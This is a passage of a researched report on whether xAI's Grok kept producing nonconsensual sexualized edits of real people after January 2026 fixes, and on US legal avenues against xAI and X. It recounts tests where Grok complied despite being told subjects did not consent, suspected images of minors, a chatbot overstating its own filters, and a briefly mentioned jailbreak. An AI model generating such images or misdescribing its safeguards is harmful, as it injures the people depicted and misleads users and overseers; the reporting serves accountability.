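Nearly all of that fall came before X's announcement, so it was mostly due to the paywall xAI had already introduced and the unannounced filter that the companies say they applied to @Grok on 8 January. The filter probably lowered the proportion of sexualized pictures more than the paywall did, because a paywall reduces the number of pictures but changes that proportion only if free users ask for sexualized pictures more often than subscribers do. The fad may also have been wearing off.

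The number of sexualized images must have fallen more than their share of @Grok's output. If the paywall had halved total output, for example, a fivefold fall in the share would mean a tenfold fall in pictures of people in minimal attire. Some of the remaining images were not failures, because subscribers could still ask for invented people in swimwear, and AI Forensics' category includes those.

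The improvement seems to have lasted. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, a summary of an investigation WIRED published in June, reports that researchers thought the filters added since January had reduced the undressing of real people. The researchers had also seen fewer such images on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, which is decent evidence because they had every reason to look for gaps. Social Media Today concluded from the same investigation that xAI seemed to have restricted access to the tools without improving the safeguards. The complaints at least partly contradict that conclusion, since a paywall alone would not tighten moderation for paying users.

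### Standalone Grok in mid-January

Peters reported that journalists at The Verge used a free account on the Grok app on the evening of 14 January to make revealing images of a person in a bikini. xAI's changes may not have fully taken effect by then, but the Associated Press got similar pictures from California the next day. Futurism's (2026) timeline of the scandal lists tests of standalone Grok by WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge, including some in Britain. WIRED's reporters used free accounts on the Grok website in Britain and the United States to remove clothing from photographs of two men. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January.

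These British results seem to conflict with the refusal message TechSpot reported in the same country. The most likely explanation is a difference in how people accessed Grok, because the geoblock X had announced did not cover the Grok website. The mid-January tests of standalone Grok therefore do not show that X's rules failed where they applied.

AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The finding doesn't show how many conversations broke xAI's rules, because xAI allows nudity of invented adults and Desmarais doesn't separate invented from real people. She also doesn't explain how the group chose the conversations, so the result can't be generalized to everything people made with Grok.

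More seriously, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures or videos of people it suspected were minors. It had found the material by 19 January, but some of it may predate xAI's changes. Whether the people shown are real matters much less when they appear to be minors. The group reported the material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that flags illegal content to platforms.

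Desmarais asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January and got a refusal, with text saying that users could no longer "reliably generate" naked or half-naked images. A chatbot's description of its own filters is weak evidence, and within a week other reporters had shown that this one overstated how well they worked.

### CBS News, and the undressing of men

CBS News tested Grok on 26 January, three days after the attorneys general wrote to xAI. A reporter agreed to be the subject, and both the free Grok app and the Grok tool for verified X users produced pictures of the reporter in transparent swimwear. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* says the tools did so on a device in Britain, and also when a VPN made the connection appear to come from Belgium or the United States.

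CBS's result is harder for xAI to explain than the earlier ones. Twelve days had passed, ample time for a change to take effect, and the test included X itself in a country where X was supposed to block such pictures. The reporter's consent doesn't excuse the failure, because the geoblock applied to all images of real people in such clothing, whether or not they had agreed. CBS did not say which tool inside X it used. It was probably the chatbot tab, and if so, the test doesn't show whether the block on public edits by @Grok worked.

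In text that came with the pictures, Grok said it had treated the edit as fiction because it did not recognize the person. The chatbot may have made this up. But if xAI's instructions did work that way, a rule against undressing "real people" would have protected almost nobody except celebrities, whom the model can recognize. Most of the women who found altered pictures under their own posts in January were not famous.

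Around 3 February, The Verge reported that Grok still undressed men, according to ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026). A male reporter uploaded photographs of himself to Grok's app, its chatbot inside X and its website, without paying for any of them. According to Engadget, Grok produced pictures of him in bikinis, fetish gear and a series of sexual positions, and added genitals he had not asked for. It sometimes blurred the result but rarely refused.

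The headline claim that Grok had stopped undressing women is less certain. ProPakistani says it had stopped "in some cases", and Engadget says only "maybe". If the filter did treat men and women differently, xAI had probably adjusted it in response to complaints, which were mostly about women. Starting with women would have been sensible, but X had promised to protect "real people", which includes men. A difference between the sexes would also affect how to interpret other tests, because WIRED's successful attempts in mid-January used photographs of men, and many of the photographs in the largest test were also of men.

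### Reuters' two rounds

Reuters published its test on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the photograph showed a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit. In some, the person was shy or had been a victim of abuse.

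The first round ran from 14 January, the day of X's announcement, to 16 January, a week before the attorneys general's letter of 23 January. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* says the reporters had warned Grok in 31 of those 45 cases that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and had said in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person.

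The second round, on 27 and 28 January, came four to five days after the letter. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%. Reuters had first asked xAI for comment five days before this round, so xAI had notice from both Reuters and the attorneys general that people doubted its safeguards. xAI sent Reuters only its usual automatic reply.

Reuters published both rounds of tests after the attorneys general wrote, so they could not have relied on either. The second round is the better test of their doubts, because some of the requests on 14 January may have come before X announced its rules. By 27 January, all the announced measures had been in place for almost two weeks.

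The fall from 82% to 67% is not good evidence that Grok had improved. With samples this small, chance would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten. The reporters also followed up in the same chats, so the requests were not independent, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. Even the lower rate offers little protection, since a user who tried three times would get at least one picture seven times out of eight even if only half of such requests succeeded.

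The reporters' prompts matter more than the exact rates. Consent is usually hard for software to verify, but in these tests the reporters often told Grok that the person did not consent. A filter could have blocked those requests based on the text alone.

Grok did not comply with 24 requests over the two rounds, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others, the reporters got no response, a generic error, or a picture of a different, apparently invented person. This substitution might have been a deliberate safeguard, since it protects the subject, or a mistake by the model.

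Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, another full version of the article, makes clear that the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and that Grok made neither. The test therefore does not support Social Media Today's later claim that it showed Grok could still generate "deepfake nudes". The reporters also confirmed that the public @Grok account was no longer producing the same flood of images. They got their sexualized images from the chatbot, but the published reports do not say whether they used it through X or through standalone Grok.

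### February to June

On 11 February, three Brazilian authorities said their preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing sexualized content of children, adolescents and non-consenting adults. Digital Policy Alert's summary of their decision, *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*, does not give the sample size, the success rate or the route used to access Grok, so it is hard to say how common the failures were. X had told the authorities that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, according to Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*. Both claims could be true, since deleting posts doesn't prevent new ones.

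Newsrooms tested only whether Grok would make sexual images of adults. In many countries, making a sexual image of a child is a crime, even to test a filter. The public evidence on whether Grok would still make CSAM therefore comes from authorities and material other people had made.

In the Netherlands, the anti-abuse organization Offlimits tested Grok on 9 March for a court case. Grok turned one uploaded photograph of a real person into a video that showed the person in a sexualized context, without checking for consent. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* reports that on the same day the companies categorically denied to Offlimits that this was still possible. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) describes the test as a courtroom demonstration, but the hearing was not until 12 March.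 According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images*, the evidence was a list of screenshots.

A single video is enough to refute a categorical denial, but it does not show how often Grok failed. At the hearing xAI also argued that it could not stop all abuse, which is much easier to defend. It may also matter that Offlimits got a video, because the January rules mentioned only images. A filter built for still pictures might miss a clip that begins with an ordinary photograph and becomes sexual a few seconds later.

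xAI's lawyers told the court that "stringent" safeguards had been in place since 20 January. CBS and Reuters both got sexualized pictures after that date, in Reuters' case from two thirds of its requests.

According to IBTimes UK, NBC published a similar report in April, and X's safety team replied that the company prohibits users from making nonconsensual explicit deepfakes and from undressing real people with its tools. The company had already prohibited much of this before January, and the tests check whether Grok would still do it despite the rules.

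For a June investigation, WIRED reporters looked through hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on the Grok website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos, including some made without the subject's consent. They showed celebrities and a politician, in some cases fully nude or in sexual acts. Some were animated or obviously artificial, but others were photorealistic. People had shared several on X within the previous few days. After WIRED asked about the material, it disappeared from the website, and X took down the links for breaking its rules.

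This evidence is stronger than a reporter's test in one way, because it comes from real users who made pictures of real women without their consent. But some of the pictures could predate the January filters, because the Grok website hides the date on which a user made a picture, and a recent link on X shows only when someone shared it. Nor can the links be used to estimate how common such pictures are, since Grok keeps a user's creations private by default.

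The table compares the main tests, except WIRED's review of existing links. "Not given" means the published reports of the test do not include that detail.

| Date | Tester | Route | Account and place | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | The Verge, in Peters | Grok app | Free; place not given | One person | Revealing images |
| 14–16 January | Reuters | Chatbot | Account not given; US and Britain | Nine reporters | 45 of 55 requests |
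| By 15 January | WIRED | Grok website | Free; US and Britain | Two photographs of men | Clothing removed |
| 20 January | Desmarais | Not given | Not given | Not given | Refused |
| 26 January | CBS News | Grok app and Grok tool in X | Free on the app, verified on X; Britain, and Belgium and US by VPN | One reporter | Transparent swimwear |
| 27–28 January | Reuters | Chatbot | Account not given; US and Britain | Reporters | 29 of 43 requests |
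| By 3 February | The Verge, in Engadget | Grok app, chatbot in X, website | Free, with no account on the website; place not given | One male reporter | Revealing and sexual images |
| By 11 February | Brazilian authorities | Not given | Not given | Minors and adults | Sexualized content, no rate given |
| 9 March | Offlimits | Not given | Not given | One real person | Sexualized video |

### How rival systems did

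Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, typically with a warning about nonconsensual content. Three of xAI's largest competitors had therefore built general-purpose systems that refused these requests by January 2026.

Reuters did not measure whether the rivals also refused legitimate requests, so a system that rejected every change to a person's clothing would pass this test perfectly. But refusing a request does not harm honest users when the person making it has said that the subject does not consent.

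By the summer, the difference between Grok and other chatbots was less clear. When WIRED tried requests similar to those used to make the material it had found, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, but Gemini refused one and produced a picture of a celebrity for another. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had obtained nude images from Grok with a method that had already worked on ChatGPT.

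No large image generator can stop every determined user, and xAI was right to say that it could not prevent all abuse. But its rivals' tools were harder to misuse. In Reuters' test, Grok fulfilled ordinary requests that openly stated a bad intention, while the rivals refused. Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes for nearly a decade, told WIRED in June that Grok had still not reached "the standard of the other mainstream tools".

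### California's provisional finding

The most favorable official assessment of Grok came from California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating xAI separately from the 35. CalMatters (2026) reported that on 16 January Bonta welcomed the company's first steps but considered their impact unclear. In late January his department, the California Department of Justice, said it had reason to believe, subject to verification, that Grok was no longer producing sexual images of children or images that were illegal in California.

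The department was talking to xAI and may have known things that outsiders did not. It may also have been relying on the company's word, which would explain the condition about verification. It was still seeking confirmation on 17 February. In Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Bonta said that xAI still permitted some sexualized content for paying subscribers.

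Grok could have made all 29 images from the second round of Reuters' test, which took place at about the same time, without disproving what the California department believed. The department was judging whether the images were illegal, while Reuters was judging whether they were sexualized. Reuters' reporters had asked for swimwear and degrading poses, without nudity or sex acts, and had used photographs of colleagues who had in fact agreed. Many statutes on intimate images do not cover such pictures.

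Reuters' results show a serious failure under the attorneys general's broader definition of an intimate image, because Grok accepted requests that described the subject as unwilling. The material AI Forensics found on 19 January and the Brazilian tests in February are more directly relevant to California's belief about children, and both give reason to doubt it. Neither is conclusive, because the AI Forensics material may have been old and the Brazilian tests came with few details.

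The fall in public images is also compatible with the failures in private, because the number of sexualized images depends on how many people ask as well as on how often Grok complies. If @Grok began refusing 95 of every 100 such requests, and most of the people who had been making them did not bother to open the app, the total would fall sharply, but a reporter who did open the app could still succeed most of the time. The evidence roughly fits this pattern, although nobody outside the company knows how many people moved to the private routes.

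The fall in public replies still did good, even though a reporter was able to produce the images in the app. But images made privately did not always stay private, and WIRED's links show that some users were still sharing such material on X in June.

### Small samples and missing logs

The tests are better evidence that Grok could still make the images than of how often it did. Reuters made 98 requests, most other testers reported only a handful, and none used a random sample of users' requests. Newsrooms also have a reason to publish failures of Grok's safeguards, since refusals are less newsworthy. Grok's refusal of Desmarais' request was reported only in an article about other people who did get images.

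Using consenting adults was ethically right, and it does little to weaken the tests, because Grok had no information showing that the subjects had consented. Their consent also meant that the pictures injured nobody and would often have been lawful.

The companies reported several changes to the filters in January alone, so a test result could be out of date within days. Image generators also include some randomness, so the same request may fail once and work the next time. Without repeated trials, a tester can't tell whether a filter has been fixed or refused the request by chance. No one is known to have repeated Reuters' test since January, so there has been no comparable public check of the company's assurance in November that it screens every prompt and every image.

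xAI's own logs could answer much of this. The company could take a random sample of requests that included a photograph, have outside reviewers judge them, and publish how often each route let a sexualized edit through. In June the companies did promise Canada's privacy commissioner quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence of how well the safeguards work, according to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). They are to go on supplying them until the problem is fully resolved.

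## What United States law could require of xAI

xAI could have ignored the letter of 23 January without breaking any law, and most signatories had announced no investigation when they wrote. Kelley Drye observes that attorneys general send such letters even where they "may not have a clear path for an enforcement action". Several laws each covered part of what they wanted from xAI, but most had a gap where the bikini pictures fell.

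### The investigations in Arizona and California

Arizona was an exception among the signatories because its attorney general, Kris Mayes, had opened an investigation of Grok on 15 January, eight days before the letter. Her office is not known to have published any result.

California did not join the 35 attorneys general and took a more confrontational approach. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Such a letter accuses the recipient of breaking the law and usually comes before a lawsuit, but it is not a court order. Bonta said that making or distributing CSAM is a crime and that xAI's practices also violated the state's civil laws. ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse* reports that he wanted a response within five days. The 35 raised only "serious concerns" that Grok's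 output might be illegal, according to the Washington State Attorney General's summary.

California is not known to have sued xAI or settled with it since. That may be partly because the state provisionally believed in late January that Grok had stopped making illegal images.

### Laws on intimate images

Every state punishes people who share intimate images without the subject's consent, and most now apply that rule to images made or altered with AI. Whether such a law applies to the January images depends on whether it covers making an image or only sharing it, and on how undressed the person shown has to be.

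New York's criminal law makes it a misdemeanor to share, but not to create, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent and with intent to harm that person emotionally, financially or physically. This includes digitally altered images. The image must show sexual conduct or an "intimate part", meaning naked genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple. An ordinary bikini covers all of these, so someone who has @Grok put a colleague in one does not break this law, even if they intend harm. New York also has a civil law on sexual deepfakes, but it too requires nudity or sexual conduct.

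When the Maryland Attorney General announced the letter, he cited state criminal statutes, including one on intimate images that covers naked buttocks. If that statute applies to altered pictures, as his citation implies, a picture altered to show someone in a thong could be illegal in Maryland but legal in New York. The Maryland statute also requires intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce.

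California's law is more useful against a company. Since 1 January 2026, it has let victims and public prosecutors sue those who knowingly facilitate sexually explicit deepfakes or recklessly help others make or share them. That could include a company that keeps a tool running after learning that people use it to make such images. But California's law also covers only images that show nudity or sexual conduct, so it has the same gap for images of people in swimwear.

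Minnesota, another signatory, regulates the toolmakers directly. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars companies from letting users generate a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that victims can sue and that companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000. The ban applies even if nobody shares the image, so it covers the chatbot and the standalone app, where most testers got their results.

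Minnesota's law against "nudified" photos probably does not apply to images of people in ordinary bikinis. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as a ban on "fake nude images", and a swimsuit covers most of what people would call intimate parts. However, Minnesota's sexual-assault law defines "intimate parts" to include the breast, buttocks and inner thigh, and many of the January edits would qualify under that definition.

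Even the strictest of these state laws therefore covers less than the attorneys general's definition of an intimate image. The attorneys general were asking xAI for something most of their legislatures had not required of anyone.

### Sexual images of children

By one count, 45 states have laws that cover AI-made CSAM. Kelley Drye points out that many attorneys general had pushed for such laws. These laws generally apply to making and possessing an image as well as sharing it.

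United States child pornography laws do not cover every picture of a child in a bikini. Their definitions usually require nudity, sexual conduct or a "lascivious" display of the genital area, and courts have disagreed about when a picture of a clothed child counts as such a display. A sexual pose or transparent fabric could determine whether it does.

It also matters whether an image shows a real child. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-made sexual images of invented children because it covered images that were not obscene. The challengers had not contested the law's provision on altered pictures of real children. A state therefore has a stronger case when Grok edits a girl's photograph than when it creates an image of a girl from a written description.

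To convict xAI, prosecutors would generally have to prove that the company knew what it was making or distributing. That is hard to prove when software processes thousands of requests an hour and no employee looks at the results. No US prosecutor is known to have charged the company.

Victims have sued instead. On 16 March, three teenagers from Tennessee, whose attorney general did not sign the letter, sued in California over CSAM that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. They want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images. That order would make the attorneys general's first demand legally binding, at least for images of children.

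A fourth plaintiff, from Wyoming, has since joined what appears to be the same case. According to Techdirt, she alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images from one photograph taken when she was 11. xAI reported him to NCMEC in February, but she says it sent only the original photograph and did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and for address data that would have helped identify him. If she is right, the report was of little use without that material. The published account does not date the images, so they may predate the January filters.

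Another proposed class action followed in August, filed by the survivor who alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a further allegation that xAI reuses Grok's own abusive output as training material. No ruling on xAI's liability is known in either case.

xAI's suit against the South Carolina user is partly an attempt to pass on the cost of such claims. The company relies on a clause in its terms of service under which users must cover losses that they cause it, and it wants him to pay for the suits that his victims have brought against xAI. Winning would not excuse xAI from paying the victims, and an individual is unlikely to be able to repay a large judgment.

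In the same complaint, xAI said that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. That number of reports is hard to reconcile with the company's April letter to Senator Grassley, which gave more than 127,000 for less than four months of the same year. xAI may have counted differently in the two documents, for example by including resubmitted reports in only one.

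### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, created a federal crime and a separate duty for platforms to remove images. The criminal provision took effect at once, so it already applied during the January surge. Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty.

For an adult's picture, the crime has these elements:

1. Someone knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person online, and the person did not consent.
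2. If AI or other software made or altered the image, a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a genuine one.
3. The person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, and it is not a matter of public concern.
4. The publisher means to cause harm, or the publication does cause it.

If the image depicts a child, the prosecutor must prove that the publisher meant to humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually. An image counts as intimate if it shows sexual conduct, sexual fluids on or from the person, or uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple. The bikini edits fall outside this definition too. The Act also does not make it a crime to create an image without publishing it, so a user who keeps a nude edit in a private chat does not violate the Act.

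The removal duty applies to a platform that mainly provides a forum for users' content. The person in an image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed written request that identifies the image. The platform has 48 hours to take it down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. An altered copy might therefore need a new request. The same definition of an intimate image applies, so this law does not require X to remove a picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she requests it.

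X is clearly a covered platform, and @Grok's posts appear on it. Standalone Grok is a harder case because it is mainly a tool for creating content rather than a forum for sharing it. Its public links to users' creations might bring it under the Act, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

The North Carolina Department of Justice noted that removal on request would soon be a federal requirement, as did Washington in its announcement. The attorneys general cannot enforce that requirement. Congress gave that job to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The FTC is not known to have brought a case against X under the Act since the requirement took effect in May 2026.

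The Act gives the person pictured no right to sue. In January 2026 the US Senate passed the Defiance Act, which would create one for sexually explicit deepfakes, but the bill was not yet law when the attorneys general wrote.

### Grok as a defective product

Product liability law lets a person injured by a badly designed car or toaster sue the manufacturer. The plaintiff usually has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous and that it caused the injury. A plaintiff suing over Grok would argue that xAI could have built a safer version at a reasonable cost. The refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama in Reuters' tests are good evidence for that argument.

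Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in mid-January. Her complaint calls Grok a "product" that people use to "undress, humiliate, and sexually exploit victims", according to *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* (Delouya and Gold). The deepfake images of her included one that a user had made from a photograph of her as a child. Her lawyer also called Grok a public nuisance, a claim that usually concerns harm to a whole community.

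xAI moved her case to federal court and sued her in Texas. It argued that she had accepted terms of service under which disputes with the company belong in Texas courts. No decision on her main claims is known.

The largest case over adults' pictures began in California on 23 January, the day of the attorneys general's letter. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, a South Carolina woman suing as Jane Doe. On 2 January she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and the next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The suit's central charge is that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and failed to build in safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

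So far the two sides have mostly disputed procedure. xAI wanted the plaintiffs, by then four, to use their real names. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge refused on 30 July because the women reasonably feared retaliation. On 28 September he also declined to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The case remains a proposed class action, meaning the judge has not yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent everyone in their position.

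Product liability claims face two difficulties here. First, courts have traditionally applied this law to physical objects, though that is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. Second, the harm here is humiliation, whereas product liability law developed around bodily injury and property damage, and many states restrict claims for distress alone. St. Clair and Doe may do better with privacy or negligence claims, although negligence claims for distress face similar problems.

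### Promises to consumers

Every state's consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices, and many also ban unfair ones. A state can therefore sue a company over what it told users about safety, whether or not each image was illegal or counts as intimate.

Baltimore used this approach first, in March 2026, under a city ordinance. The complaint by the City of Baltimore (2026) calls xAI's and X's rules against nonconsensual sexual content "deceptive misrepresentations", on the grounds that the companies were violating them through Grok. A social network can normally argue that a rule against abuse is honest even if some users break it, but that is harder when the offending posts come from @Grok, a sister company's account. The city is seeking penalties and a court order, and no judgment is known.

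On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia became the first signatories known to have sued. Both attorneys general are Democrats, and no Republican who signed the letter is known to have sued yet. Virginia filed in state court in Richmond under its Consumer Protection Act, and Oregon filed in state court in Multnomah County under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act.

Virginia's suit treats X's description of the January changes as an offense in itself. According to Rankin, the state alleges that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements about stopping edits of real people in revealing clothes, when users could still make such pictures in the standalone app and website. Virginia also says the companies were slow to react when users openly traded prompts for getting around the filters.

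The exact wording of X's announcement gives the company some defense. It said the main block applied to "the Grok account", and the best evidence is that this account did largely stop producing the images the block covered. But courts in such cases look at the impression a statement leaves on ordinary people, and X did not mention that other ways to make the images were still open. Reporters at major news organizations took the announcement to cover Grok generally, so many users probably did too.

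Silverman reports that Oregon makes a similar argument about the "zero tolerance" policy and alleges that the companies lacked several safeguards common in the industry, including adequate testing before release and independent evaluation. Oregon's justice department also said that nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still public on X a week or more after the group identified them. The sample contained 101 such images, so that would be about 30.

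Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. If each of a million misled users counted as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion, but it could be only tens of thousands of dollars if the court counted each misleading statement instead. Both states also want the companies to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

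The requested court orders matter more than the money for meeting the attorneys general's demands. A judge could require filters on every route to the image tools, or outside audits, and penalize violations. A settlement could contain the same terms. There is no such order or settlement yet. The complaints rely heavily on news reports, but the states will be able to demand the companies' internal records if the cases go forward.

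Consumer law protects people who use a service, but many of the women in the pictures had never used Grok, and some had no X account. A court order could still help them, even though they are not the people X allegedly misled.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main reason people rarely win suits against social networks over users' posts. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a website from suits over information the website helped to make, because the law defines the maker as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content.

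xAI can argue that the user created the picture by supplying the photograph and the instruction, and that Grok is a neutral tool like a word processor. Courts have protected tools that simply carry out users' choices. In a leading case about a roommate-finding site, Roommates.com (2008), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a site loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

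xAI's position looks weak on that test because its own model generated the realistic body in a bikini that made the result harmful. Ron Wyden, the US senator who co-wrote Section 230, has said it does not protect what a company's own AI produces. But his opinion does not bind judges, and no appeals court is known to have settled the question for image generators.

X Corp. did not run the @Grok account, so it could argue that xAI was the "someone else" who provided the picture. But the two companies had the same owner, and X Corp. built Grok into its app. A court might treat them as partners in creating the images, or it might protect X Corp. while letting the case against xAI proceed.

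Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that X and other challengers defeated a California statute that would have made large platforms remove deceptive election deepfakes. The judge ruled against the state because the statute conflicted with Section 230. The statute concerned users' posts, so the decision does little to help xAI when its own model generated the image.

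Section 230 immunity does not block federal criminal prosecutions, so it would not protect either company under the criminal part of the Take It Down Act. It also does not cover claims about a company's own promises, which makes the deception claims in Virginia, Oregon and Baltimore less vulnerable to an immunity defense than claims about Grok's design.

If a judge in California rejects the defense, xAI will probably have to wait a long time to appeal. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal such rulings immediately, holding that it had no power to hear the appeals at that stage (*CA v. Meta 9th Cir Op*, 2026). A defendant in xAI's position would have to hand over documents and perhaps go through a trial before appealing, which makes a settlement more attractive.

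### The First Amendment and Minnesota's ban

xAI used the First Amendment to attack Minnesota's law before the state could enforce it. It sued Attorney General Keith Ellison, one of the 35 signatories, on 27 July. Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, quotes its description of the law as an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Courts generally uphold a content-based law only if the state has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than it needs to. A law is overbroad if it catches too much protected speech along with the speech that the state may punish.

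Minnesota clearly has a strong reason for its ban. State supreme courts, including Minnesota's own in 2020, have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. The ban's scope is easier to criticize. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, which mentions no exception for people who consent, the ban depends on what the picture shows. Without one, a company could not let an adult make a nude version of her own photograph. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for Musk or nudify apps, also considers the law not narrow enough.

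The courts have not yet decided that question. On 31 July the federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He refused a longer-lasting order on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on the delay and on xAI's failure to show harm that could not be undone. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him as calling the constitutional issues "complex". xAI had told him it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines, so it could evidently turn them off state by state.

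The US Justice Department supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). On 2 October the regional federal appeals court blocked enforcement while xAI appeals, pausing the most direct American attempt to regulate a tool like Grok. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is little indication of who will win.

The First Amendment is a weak defense to the deception claims, because states may punish misleading statements about a product. It is a stronger but still uncertain defense to suits over Grok's design, because xAI can argue that the pictures are protected expression, while the plaintiffs can argue that they are the output of a faulty product. In the Character.AI case, the judge was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

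### One bikini picture

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself in a winter coat. A stranger replies "put her in a bikini", and the @Grok account posts a realistic result under her photograph. This is close to what Jane Doe says happened to her. CSAM law does not apply, because the woman is an adult. The table shows who might be liable under the other laws.

| Law | The stranger | xAI | X Corp. |
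|---|---|---|---|
| New York's intimate-image laws | No, because no intimate part is naked | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Minnesota's ban, if it takes effect again | No, because it targets companies | Only if "intimate part" has a broad meaning | The same, if it counts as offering the tool |
| Take It Down Act, crime | No | No | No |
| Take It Down Act, removal | No duty | No duty | No duty, because the picture is not "intimate" |
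| Product liability or negligence | Possible for negligence, but unlikely | Possible | Possible, but weaker |
| Consumer protection | No | Possible, for its own promises | Possible, for its rules and the 14 January announcement |
| Privacy and harassment law | Possible | Possible | Possible, but Section 230 may protect it |

The last row covers older rules that differ from state to state. Many states, though not New York, let people sue over a highly offensive false impression of them, even if it involves no nudity. Many states also forbid companies to use someone's likeness commercially without permission. Doe could argue that xAI used hers to promote Grok, though a court might decide that answering one user's request is not advertising. Harassment laws could apply to the stranger, but usually only if he persisted or threatened her.

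In a consumer protection case, the date the picture was made also matters. For a picture made on 3 January, the states would have to rely on the companies' general rules and assurances. If @Grok had made it on 20 January, they could also cite X's specific promise that the account no longer made such pictures.

Several of these answers would change if the request were slightly different. One of the strangers who targeted Maddie asked Grok to replace her bikini with dental floss. A picture like that might show a nipple or the pubic area, and if it did, it would count as intimate under New York law and the Take It Down Act. X would have to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The stranger could be prosecuted, although his lawyers would probably argue that @Grok published the picture. Federal law treats a person who willfully causes someone else to commit a prohibited act as if he had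 committed it himself, but no court is known to have decided whether that rule applies when the "someone else" is a chatbot's account.

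## How regulators outside the United States judged the changes

Several governments had powers over Grok that the 35 attorneys general lacked, and some used them before the letter went out. A few accepted xAI's changes within days. Others opened investigations, most of which were still open in December 2026.

### The blocks in Southeast Asia

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. At that point the paywall was the only restriction xAI had announced. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, two days after X announced its wider restrictions, so its government evidently did not think the announcement was enough.

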